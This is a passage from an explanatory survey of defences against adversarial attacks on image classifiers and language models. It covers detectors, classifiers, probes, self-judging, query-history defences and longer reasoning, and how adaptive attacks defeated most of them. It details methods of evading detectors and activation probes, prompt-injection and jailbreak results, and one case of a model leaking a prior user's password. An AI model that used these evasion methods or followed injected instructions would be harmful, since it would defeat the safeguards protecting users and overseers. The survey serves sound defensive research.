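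Prompt injection is also hard to clean out because legitimate content often contains instructions. Recipes and software manuals consist largely of them, and a user may want an agent to follow the instructions in an email. A cleaner that deleted every instruction would make many documents useless. It might also miss hostile text written as a statement of fact, such as a false notice that the user has already approved a payment.

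A cleaner also cannot always identify hostile instructions from their wording. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's bill, and an email gives new bank details. The email could be worded identically whether it came from the plumber or a thief. To decide whether to use the new details, the agent needs information about who sent the email and what the user authorised, which rewriting the text cannot supply.

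## Detecting and rejecting hostile inputs

A detector rejects suspicious inputs or outputs instead of repairing them. Its job looks easier than a classifier's because it doesn't need to restore the altered picture of the panda, or even recognize the panda.

No camera would produce the pattern added to the panda image. Altered images might therefore differ measurably from ordinary ones, even if people can't see the difference, and a detector could look for it.

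Detectors can err by letting hostile inputs through or by rejecting harmless ones. The share of harmless inputs a detector rejects is its false-alarm rate. A detector that rejects everything stops every attack, so a low attack success rate means little unless the false-alarm rate is also low.

### Ten detectors for images

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detection methods from seven papers. Three of the methods used a second neural network to recognize adversarial images. The others ran statistical tests on the images or on the original network's internal activity, or they blurred or randomized the input.

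Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods against three attackers. The first doesn't know that the detector exists, the second knows everything about it, and the third knows its type but has to develop attacks on a copy it builds. Six of the methods did much worse than their designers had believed even against the first attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger general-purpose attack. The second attacker beat all ten. Five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Attacks that the third attacker developed on a copy also worked.

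Grosse and colleagues built a detector by adding an eleventh class, for adversarial images, to a handwritten-digit classifier. It caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. An attacker who knew about the eleventh class could treat it as one more answer to avoid, and succeeded every time. The average distortion needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

Gong and colleagues' detector, one of the three that He and colleagues later beat in combination, is a separate network. Carlini and Wagner joined it to the digit classifier to make a single function with eleven scores. The first ten were the classifier's own scores F₁(x) to F₁₀(x), and the eleventh was

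(D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Fⱼ(x)

where D(x) is positive when the detector considers the image adversarial. The eleventh score is then the highest whenever the detector would reject the image. An ordinary attack on this function, aimed at one of the first ten answers, has to fool the classifier and the detector together. It succeeded every time, with an average distortion of 2.31.

They chose that formula because it keeps the two goals on a similar scale. A gradient search works poorly when one goal varies thousands of times as much as the other, and the most obvious ways of combining them often made a detector look far more robust than it was.

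Grosse's and Gong's methods were not meant for colour photographs and failed on them even when the attacker didn't know about the defence. Catching 70% of attacks meant also rejecting 40% of ordinary pictures.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that adversarial images do not intrinsically have the properties researchers had believed they did. The detectors had learned features produced by particular attacks, and an attacker who knows which features a detector relies on can search for an adversarial image without them.

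### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier. This is a more general reason to doubt new detectors than the ten earlier failures, which don't show that an eleventh detector will fail.

The proof treats the detector as a classifier that may also reject. Suppose it labels an ordinary image x correctly, and for every altered image within distance ε of x it either gives the right label or rejects. Now someone submits an image x̂ that lies within ε/2 of x. The new classifier works as follows:

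1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts.
3. Return the detector's label for that image.

The search always finds an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. If the search finds another image x′ first, the label is still right, because x′ is at most ε/2 from x̂ and x̂ is at most ε/2 from x. That puts x′ within ε of x, where the detector never gives a wrong label. In coding theory, the same argument shows that a code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

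The classifier withstands changes only half as large as the detector does, and it is too slow to use in practice. It has to check every image within a given distance, which is computationally intractable when the detector is a neural network.

Tramèr argues that even an unusable robust classifier would be a breakthrough, because it would need no more training data than the detector did, and a shortage of data seems to be what limits robust classifiers. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does far worse on new ones, and in 2021 nobody knew how to close that gap with more computation. Tramèr presents this as evidence rather than proof, since someone might yet find a way to do so.

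The theorem gives a quick plausibility check for any published detector, which is to compare its claimed robustness with that of the best robust classifier at half the distance. Tramèr applied this check to 14 detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector's claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of size 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another detector supposedly withstood changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. Feinman and colleagues' detector, another of the three in He and colleagues' combination, was also among the 12. Most of the designers had tested only against fixed attacks.

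The theorem also works in reverse. Given a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2, a defender can build a detector for changes of size ε by rejecting any image if the classifier gives a different label to some image within ε/2 of it. This detector is just as slow, and it also rejects every ordinary image on which the classifier isn't robust, so clean accuracy falls to the level of robust accuracy.

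Together the two results suggest that the option to reject inputs roughly doubles the size of change a system can withstand. Defences with mathematical proofs fit this estimate closely. When Tramèr wrote, the best proven classifier for CIFAR-10 kept 39% accuracy against an attacker who could change each colour value by 4 steps out of 255, and a recent proven detector kept 37% at 8 steps. Detection is therefore easier than classification, but much harder than the designers of detectors had assumed.

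### Twelve defences for language models

The theorem relies on a measure of distance between hostile and ordinary inputs, so it doesn't apply to jailbreaks and prompt injections. Evidence about detecting those has to come from testing detectors with attacks.

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, six of them detectors of some kind. Their automated attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning or a search in which a language model proposes variations, whichever was most likely to work on each defence. They also ran an online competition with over 500 participants. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

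| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks out the trusted text in a prompt | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | adds an instruction optimised against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | trains the model against prompt injection | 100% |
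| MetaSecAlign | trains the model against prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI | detector | over 90% |
| PromptGuard | detector | over 90% |
| Model Armor | detector, sold by Google | over 90% |
| PIGuard | detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | hidden test | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | hidden test | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Static tests had given very different figures. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1% of a standard set of prompt injections, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. The tests used different tasks, so the table can't rank the defences. The three trained defences changed the model's weights, so the failures were not limited to protection added from outside.

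Three of the four ordinary detectors are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The design of the fourth, Model Armor, is secret. Many of the inputs that got past these detectors contained nothing obviously hostile and read like routine office notices. A detector that doesn't know what the user asked for can catch such an input only by also rejecting many genuine notices, and these detectors already had higher false-alarm rates than the other defences. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

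The search attack had access to the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider might not have. The human participants had only limited information and feedback but still produced 123 successful injections against the detectors, even in the strictest setting.

The last two defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a language model the suspicious text and tells it to ignore that text and repeat a secret key. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably redirected it, so the system rejects the text. MELON runs an agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the agent's tools returned in the first run. If the agent takes the same actions again, they probably came from instructions in that material.

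The attacker never had to guess either secret, so neither worked like a cryptographic key. Against Data Sentinel, Nasr and colleagues found text that passed the test and still made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. MELON depends on a hostile instruction having the same effect in both runs. The search found instructions that took effect only in the real run, succeeding 76% of the time without any information about the defence.

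The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected group of scenarios and defences, and the human participants succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the human figure measures what a crowd of several hundred can find, not how good a typical attacker is. The crowd is probably the better model of the attackers that a system open to the public will face.

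Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, since they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

### Classifiers around deployed models

The best results for detectors come from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that tries to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get a model to answer most forbidden questions on a subject. The developers use a written "constitution" of harmful and permitted content to generate large amounts of training data. One classifier screens the user's prompt, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking the system.

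According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), that design added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of real users' queries. Another weakness was that the output classifier checked the reply without the prompt, so a reply in disguised language could look innocent even when the prompt made its meaning clear.

Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested an updated version of the 2025 design and then improved it in three stages:

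- The exchange classifier judges each part of the reply together with the prompt.
- The two-stage cascade runs a small classifier on everything and a larger one only on the roughly 10% of exchanges that the small one flags. Since a flag from the first stage leads to a second look and not to a refusal, the first stage can afford many false alarms.
- The production system replaces the first stage with a probe of the guarded model's internal activity.

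A probe adds very little computation because it reads internal activity that the model has already computed. By one estimate, a probe on one open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token, or piece of a word, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

Training the probe takes some care. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge a reply while the model is still writing it. Two replies may begin with the same innocent paragraph and only one of them turn harmful. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger it. They then weight the training error at each token t by

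w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where z_t is the averaged score and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. Most of the weight goes to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. Training therefore barely penalises the probe for treating an innocent opening as innocent, but it penalises a confident false alarm heavily.

When the probe flags an exchange, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, examines it too. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. On about 7,000 stored jailbreak attempts, the probe and classifier made less similar errors than a pair of separate classifiers, and combining them worked better than using either alone. This fits the idea behind ensembles. However, the test was static, and the researchers chose the weights on the same data.

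In the main adaptive test, paid testers looked for a strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A breach counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk breaches | Breaches per million attempts | Added computation, relative to the first system | Real queries refused |
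|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system. The one high-risk breach took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a strategy that got the model to answer all eight questions. If the 2025 design's overhead was still about 23%, the production system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

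The improvement in robustness is less certain than the reductions in computation and refusals, which are large and easy to measure. At the 2025 design's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The tests also used different guarded models and, for some systems, different questions and rewards.

The paid testers also found no strategy that got the cascade to answer all eight questions, but experts outside that programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The production system might also have universal jailbreaks that its testers missed. Those testers worked by submitting queries, so their results show little about an attacker who has the probe's weights and can search against it directly. A search guided by a probe's output completely defeated the probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed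 tested.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic now sells one model under two names, and the difference between them is outside the weights. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says Mythos's more permissive safeguards are the only difference.

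Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that, for most applications, queries flagged by Fable's safeguards are sent to another model instead of being refused. Cybersecurity queries go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and biology queries go to Opus 5. A false alarm then gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer, so Anthropic can make the detectors more sensitive. A hostile query that triggers them reaches only a model that can do less damage.

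Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a rough idea of how much safeguards lower a model's performance. On a test of scientific research, Mythos scores 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. For tests of hacking and protein design, Anthropic lists only Mythos's scores, so the loss on these guarded subjects is unknown and probably much larger.

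Fable's safeguards have a similar design to the production system above. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that in the earlier Fable 5, a first stage screens the model's internal activity and a second applies a classifier. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026, it added a classifier against the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that this classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". This shows that Anthropic closed a known hole, but it is a static result for one technique.

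### Why a narrow subject may be easier to guard

Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the detectors they attacked, while those that Cunningham and colleagues built mostly withstood attack. Part of the difference is in how the two groups count. Nasr and colleagues' 90% attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the search eventually worked, however many attempts it took, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' five breaches per million is a rate per attempt. If one successful attack is enough to break a defence, Cunningham and colleagues' production system isn't robust either, since somebody got past it.

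But the two jobs also differ. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for details of nerve agent production, so a classifier can refuse every request near the subject, and even start out too broad, while inconveniencing hardly anyone. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier and refined it later, because developing a precise one first would have delayed the release.

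The attacker also has to get the forbidden information out in a usable form, which gives the defender a second chance to catch it in the reply. Disguising the reply tends to make it less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. These losses matter because someone planning a weapon needs many correct answers in a row. But the two attacks differed widely in their effect, so a cleverer disguise might reduce accuracy less.

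A detector of prompt injections has none of these advantages. Like a purifier, it often can't determine from the wording alone whether the user would want an instruction followed. The attacker may need only one unwanted action, such as deleting a file, which looks the same in the agent's output as an action the user requested. Closing the account would punish the victim, because the attacker isn't the account holder.

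Cybersecurity falls somewhere between the two. The subject has recognisable boundaries, but people who defend networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. Anthropic therefore lets security teams prove who they are and then relaxes the safeguards for them. The vetting establishes who is asking and why, which the detector can't get from the text.

### A limit on filters weaker than the model

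A detector usually has to use less compute than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, at least for some models and under certain cryptographic assumptions, hostile inputs can get past any such detector.

Their main theorem uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In the classic version, the maker multiplies two large secret primes p and q to get n, picks a number r, and asks for the result of squaring it t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. A solver who doesn't know p and q apparently has to do the squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help. The maker can instead find the remainder e when 2ᵗ is divided by (p−1)(q−1), then raise r to the power e and take the remainder after division by n.

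With p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker finds that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, then computes 2⁴ = 16. The shortcut saves little work here but an enormous amount when t is in the billions.

The proof then hides a harmful request inside an innocent prompt:

1. The attacker takes a program that writes varied, harmless prompts. It chooses its words partly at random, so each string of random bits leads to a particular prompt.
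2. The attacker encrypts the harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
3. The attacker runs the program with these bits in place of truly random ones, and gets a prompt that looks like any other.
4. The model works backwards from the prompt to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. It must either let the attack through or reject harmless prompts too.

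The weak point is step 4, since no ordinary language model decodes its prompts like this. The theorem shows only that such a model could exist. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones later. Their result matters most to someone who must guard a model they don't trust, and much less to a company worried mainly about its users.

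They also prove several related results, each with its own assumption:

| What fails | Which filters | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Screening prompts | those much faster than the model | time-lock puzzles exist |
| Screening prompts, when the attacker and the model share a secret key | any efficient filter | one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Screening prompts, when the model has a public key | any efficient filter | public-key encryption exists |
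| Screening outputs | any efficient filter, even one with more computing power than the model | time-lock puzzles exist |

"Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A further theorem shows that filters which rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them also fail if someone can build a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in text, that survives the same rewriting.

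The theorems depend on these cryptographic assumptions, and nobody has proved any of them. A filter that could factor n quickly, for example with a large quantum computer, would have the maker's shortcut. Researchers have since built time-lock puzzles from learning with errors, a different problem that they believe even quantum computers can't solve quickly. If a new algorithm made code-breaking faster but still not efficient, the attacker would only have to use larger numbers. If an algorithm could efficiently break every possible one-way function, all the results in the table would lose their support, though that alone wouldn't show anyone how to build a good filter.

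Even if the theorems' assumptions hold, a defender still has several options. The theorems apply only to filters that see the model from outside, so they don't cover a probe that reads the model's internal activity. They also don't cover a prompt filter with as much computing power as the model, unless the model is cooperating with the attacker. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model. That objection is fair when the filter has to be as capable as the model at everything.

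Output filters also remain possible where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem about outputs covers harm that nobody can see in the text itself, such as the bad effects of a business plan that appear only when someone carries it out. It doesn't rule out filtering readable instructions for making a nerve agent, which a filter can recognise whatever form the request took.

Finally, the proof works only if harmless prompts vary widely, because the hidden message replaces the randomness in them. If a system accepts only fifty fixed commands, an attacker can hide less than six bits in each command, and a filter only has to check inputs against the list.

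## Self-monitoring, memory and longer reasoning

An agent can also guard itself instead of relying on a separate filter. While it runs, it can judge its own inputs, outputs or internal activity, remember earlier attempts to fool it, and reason for longer before it acts. A judge that uses the agent's own model has all of that model's abilities, which most filters lack.

### A model as its own judge

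The simplest self-check is to show a model its input or its draft answer and ask whether anything is wrong with it. Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, had ready-made language models judge inputs and outputs this way, without extra training. This lowered attack success rates more than commonly used moderation services did, and more than Llama Guard 2, a model built to detect harmful content. They also attacked the judge and found it harder to fool than existing defences, though these were the designers' own tests.

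An input that misleads a model may also mislead the same model when it acts as judge. Ghanem argues that this is likely even without an attacker, because a model tends to make mistakes that its training has made look right, and so tends to miss them on review. Ghanem cites Panickssery and colleagues, who found that language models recognise and favour their own output when they evaluate it.

Ghanem suggests measuring the problem by dividing the judge's miss rate on the model's own mistakes by its miss rate on independently planted mistakes. A ratio of 1 means the judge and the model fail independently. If the judge misses 30% of the model's own mistakes but only 10% of planted ones, the ratio is 3, and a test with planted mistakes would underestimate the judge's miss rate by a factor of three.

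A judge can still help if its job is easier than the model's. Finding the two prime factors of a large number is hard, for example, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) gives an example from language models. Its benchmark, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), has one model attack another. In one scenario, the defender is a coding assistant whose context includes a previous user's password. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to share the password, then printed it while explaining how to encode special characters. In a larger run, it revealed the password in 30 of 60 battles. A short program that searched each reply for the password would have caught the leak, but would miss the password in encoded form.

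A judge can also help if it sees different information than the agent does. If it sees only the user's request and the agent's proposed action, the author of a hostile email can't address it directly. But it also has less information to judge by, which was the weakness of Anthropic's early output classifier.

Sometimes telling the model what to check is enough. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defender's instructions telling it to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 26%. In the two scenarios where attackers claimed false authority, for instance by forging new review scores for a rejected paper, successful attacks fell from 23 in 90 battles to none. The paragraph did not help with the leaked password, and the rule could backfire if an attacker wrote the earlier text.

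Using a different model as the judge should reduce the overlap. When Jain and colleagues replayed input sequences that had beaten one model, the sequences worked in 67% of trials against the same model and in 12% against the other two. But the 12% is an average, and attacks developed against GPT-5.4 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials. As with ensembles, low transfer is also weak evidence of protection against an attacker who searches for inputs that fool both the model and its judge.

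Probes use a different source of information: the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next. A typical probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. A probe could catch the attack if some layers still respond to the altered panda as a panda even when the model answers "gibbon".

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) tested this hope with 52 probes across the layers of an image classifier, each trained to identify the image's subject. The probes on early layers stayed accurate when the attack targeted only the classifier's final answer, though those on later layers did worse. An attack that also targeted the probes fooled them on far more layers, just as a targeted search defeated the probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested.

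### Remembering earlier attempts

A judge that looks at each input separately can't tell that somebody is experimenting on it. Many black-box attackers submit thousands of slightly different versions of one image and watch how the answers change. Ordinary users rarely do this. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of each user's queries and looking for runs of similar ones:

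1. A small network converts each image into 256 numbers. Its training gives similar numbers to rotated, shifted or brightened copies of the same picture.
2. The detector finds the 50 most similar images among the user's earlier queries and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, the service closes the account.

The detector's threshold was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary images. One standard attack needed about 14,700 queries to fool the classifier and triggered 288 detections, so the attacker would have needed about 288 accounts. That is one detection every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier images.

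Chen and colleagues then tried to evade their own detector by disguising each query with a random change, such as a different brightness, that would rarely affect the classifier's answer. The best disguises came from a network trained to produce them, and attacks using it succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections on average. If the service kept queries for 100 hours, an attacker with one account would need over a year to make the same queries slowly enough to avoid detection.

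The detector can't help if the attacker develops an adversarial image on another model and submits it once. Chen and colleagues suggested adding adversarial training against these transferred attacks, but this raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%, which brings back the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy. The detector also can't stop an attacker who will accept any misclassified image, because a classifier that gets 8% of ordinary images wrong will produce one in about 13 attempts.

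Accounts are often cheap to create in bulk, so *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with those of all users. The system rounds the pixel values, scrambles many short segments of the image with a function that is hard to reverse, and stores some of the results as a fingerprint. Similar images have mostly the same fingerprint, so the system rejects any query whose fingerprint matches an earlier one too closely. It detected most attacks within two to six queries, whereas they would have needed thousands to succeed. Li and colleagues reported a 0% attack success rate, even when attackers persisted after rejections.

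Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found that attackers can use a detector's rejections to evade it. A rejection means that a query was too close to an earlier one, so the attacker can learn how far apart queries need to be. Feng and colleagues adapted six standard attacks to do this and tried them on Blacklight and two similar detectors. On every dataset, at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time against each detector tested. Standard attacks were enough against Chen and colleagues' detector, because newer ones used so few queries that an attacker could finish with two or three accounts.

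The detectors made attacks only slightly more expensive. On small colour photographs, one attack took about 1,500 queries against Blacklight, compared with 900 against an undefended model. At cloud prices, the difference was less than a dollar, and the largest increase in any test was about $18.

Feng and colleagues also tried several repairs. A stricter threshold raised Blacklight's false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When they combined Blacklight with another detector, the best attack still succeeded 95% of the time. A service could hide its rejections by giving random answers, but then someone who submitted the same ordinary picture twice might get a wrong answer. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on detection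 rates for a broad class of such detectors, which have to accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks.

Query history looks more useful against an attacker who resubmits the same input until a randomized defence fails to block it, since identical queries are easy to recognise. The attacker would have to change the input enough to evade the detector without breaking the attack.

The early evidence on text is similar. Blacklight cut a synonym-swapping attack's success rate from 100% to 0%, but Feng and colleagues raised it back to 78% by changing more words, about 20% of them on average. *From static to adaptive* (2025) proposes storing past jailbreaks in a memory bank so that a detector can quickly recognise them if they recur.

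### Defenders that forget

Language models usually start each session with no record of earlier ones, which gives a persistent attacker an advantage. Jain and colleagues measured it by giving an attacking model up to 15 rounds to make a defender break a rule, for example by approving an expense claim it should reject. The attacker saw all its earlier attempts and the replies to them, while the defender started afresh each round. Three models, since superseded, each played both sides in 945 battles over 21 scenarios. The table gives the attack success rate against each defender:

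| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

All three would have looked almost unbreakable in a test that stopped after one round, and the rates were still rising when the battles ended. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures from an earlier count, from 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds.

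Repetition alone doesn't explain the increase. On three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers who also had 15 attempts but no record of them won none.

Memory seemed to help the defender a lot. In another experiment with three scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender could see the earlier rounds. But 12 of the 14 prevented successes came from a single scenario, in which the defender listed tasks from a meeting transcript. The result also depended on the attacker's instructions. An attacker instructed to expect a defender with a memory won 2 of 54 battles against a defender without one and 8 of 54 against a defender with one. These numbers are small, but memory could plausibly help an attacker, which can build on whatever the defender has already accepted.

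A defender's memory also has to persist across sessions, or an attacker can erase it by starting a new one. But keeping records across users can expose private data, as when the coding assistant leaked a previous user's password.

Results on the same benchmark show that the rest of the software around a model can matter a lot. Jain and colleagues ran an open competition in which every team used the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, and wrote its own attacking and defending software. Attackers beat the organisers' basic defender in 29.6% of battles. The best defender that ran reliably lost 8.5%, and it wasn't just refusing everything, since its team's software gave helpful answers to 97.8% of harmless requests at the first attempt. However, the harmless requests came from different scenarios than the attacks, and attackers had at most ten rounds.

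### Computing for longer

Some image defences use extra computation at run time. Before classifying each image, they repeatedly adjust either the image or the network to improve some score. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine of these defences on small colour photographs and found that every one was less robust than its designers had reported.

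Five of the nine defences used a classifier that was already robust, with 49% to 67% accuracy under attack without the added defence. Adding the defence left accuracy unchanged for one classifier and lowered it by 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points for the other four, while taking 2 to 407 times as long per image. The remaining four defences used classifiers with little or no robustness and made them somewhat more robust. The biggest improvement was from 0% to 33.7%, at 176 times the running time, and the defence's designers had claimed 69.7%. The slowest defence took 518 times as long and added 3.7 points. A defender would have done better using any of the five robust classifiers with no extra computation.

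The original tests had familiar faults. The designers tested one defence on images that an automated tool had built to fool the underlying classifier. When that tool fails, it returns the original picture, so most of the supposed attacks were unaltered photographs. In Croce and colleagues' own runs, accuracy was 60.9% on such images and 52.2% on images built to be as misleading as possible. The classifier alone scored 53.9%.

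Reasoning models use extra computation to work through a problem in more steps. Longer reasoning also improves their ordinary performance, so the defender uses more computation without losing accuracy. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested longer reasoning as a defense at OpenAI with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and a version of o1 that accepts images. They varied how long the models reasoned and did not train them against the attacks.

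| Task | Attack | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and harder mathematics | many examples of wrong answers in the prompt | success falls towards zero |
| Arithmetic and harder mathematics | another model revises the attack up to 25 times | success falls |
| Arithmetic and harder mathematics | white-box search over the model's internal word representations | success falls in nearly all tasks, but a strong enough attack still works |
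| Answering a question from a web page | instructions hidden in the page | success falls to zero in most settings |
| Refusing harmful requests | 35 known jailbreaks | the model resists better |
| Refusing harmful requests | another model rewrites each request | little or no improvement |
| Classifying altered images | images made to fool other models | accuracy rises |

In the mathematical tasks, the attacker controlled a marked section of the prompt that the models had instructions to ignore. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the right answer plus one. Attack success didn't always fall steadily as the models reasoned more. When the attacker wanted seven times the right answer, a little reasoning made the attack work better, probably because the model needed some computation to carry out the attacker's instructions. With more reasoning, success fell towards zero.

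Longer reasoning helped most when the rules were clear. The model that rewrote harmful requests often found a wording that no longer clearly broke any rule, usually within a few attempts, however long the defender reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues compare the defender to a judge and its rules to the law. More time helps the judge apply the law to an unusual case but doesn't close loopholes in it. They add that the defender must already be able to tell instructions from data, which longer reasoning doesn't guarantee.

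They also had forty people attack o1-preview without knowing how long it would reason. The testers averaged 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning settings, between 15 and 17 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Doubling the attacker's work is useful, but a determined attacker can easily make 23 attempts.

Attackers can also target the model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made other attacks on it more successful. A monitor could look for unusually short reasoning. But at all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops.

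Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, showed that smaller open models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also become more robust when they reason for longer. But when the attacker can see the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A longer chain has more places where a secret or a harmful detail might appear.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that even light training on attacked data increases the benefit. Longer reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for robust weights, which limits its usefulness to anyone hoping to avoid changing them.

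Results from 2026 are mixed. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) spread the parts of a harmful request through a text, so that a model had to piece them together. In short texts, the share of safe responses from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium, but only to 92% at high. What a model reasons about may matter more than how long it reasons. In one set of attacks that *RAPO* (2026) examined, safety took up 27.9% of the reasoning when the model refused and 15.7% when the attack succeeded. The share devoted to safety shrank as attacks became more complex.

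Reasoning can make models more vulnerable to prompt injection. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that switching reasoning on raised attack success against the model Qwen-Flash in nearly all settings, in one case from 33% to 66% on banking tasks. The model had become better at carrying out complicated hostile instructions but not at recognising them. In Zaremba and colleagues' web page test, by contrast, the hidden instructions called only for a single irrelevant word, which is probably easier to recognise as hostile. Attackers can also target the reasoning stage in newer open-weight models. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 50% with hostile text that imitated a model's own reasoning.

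## Limiting what a deceived component can do

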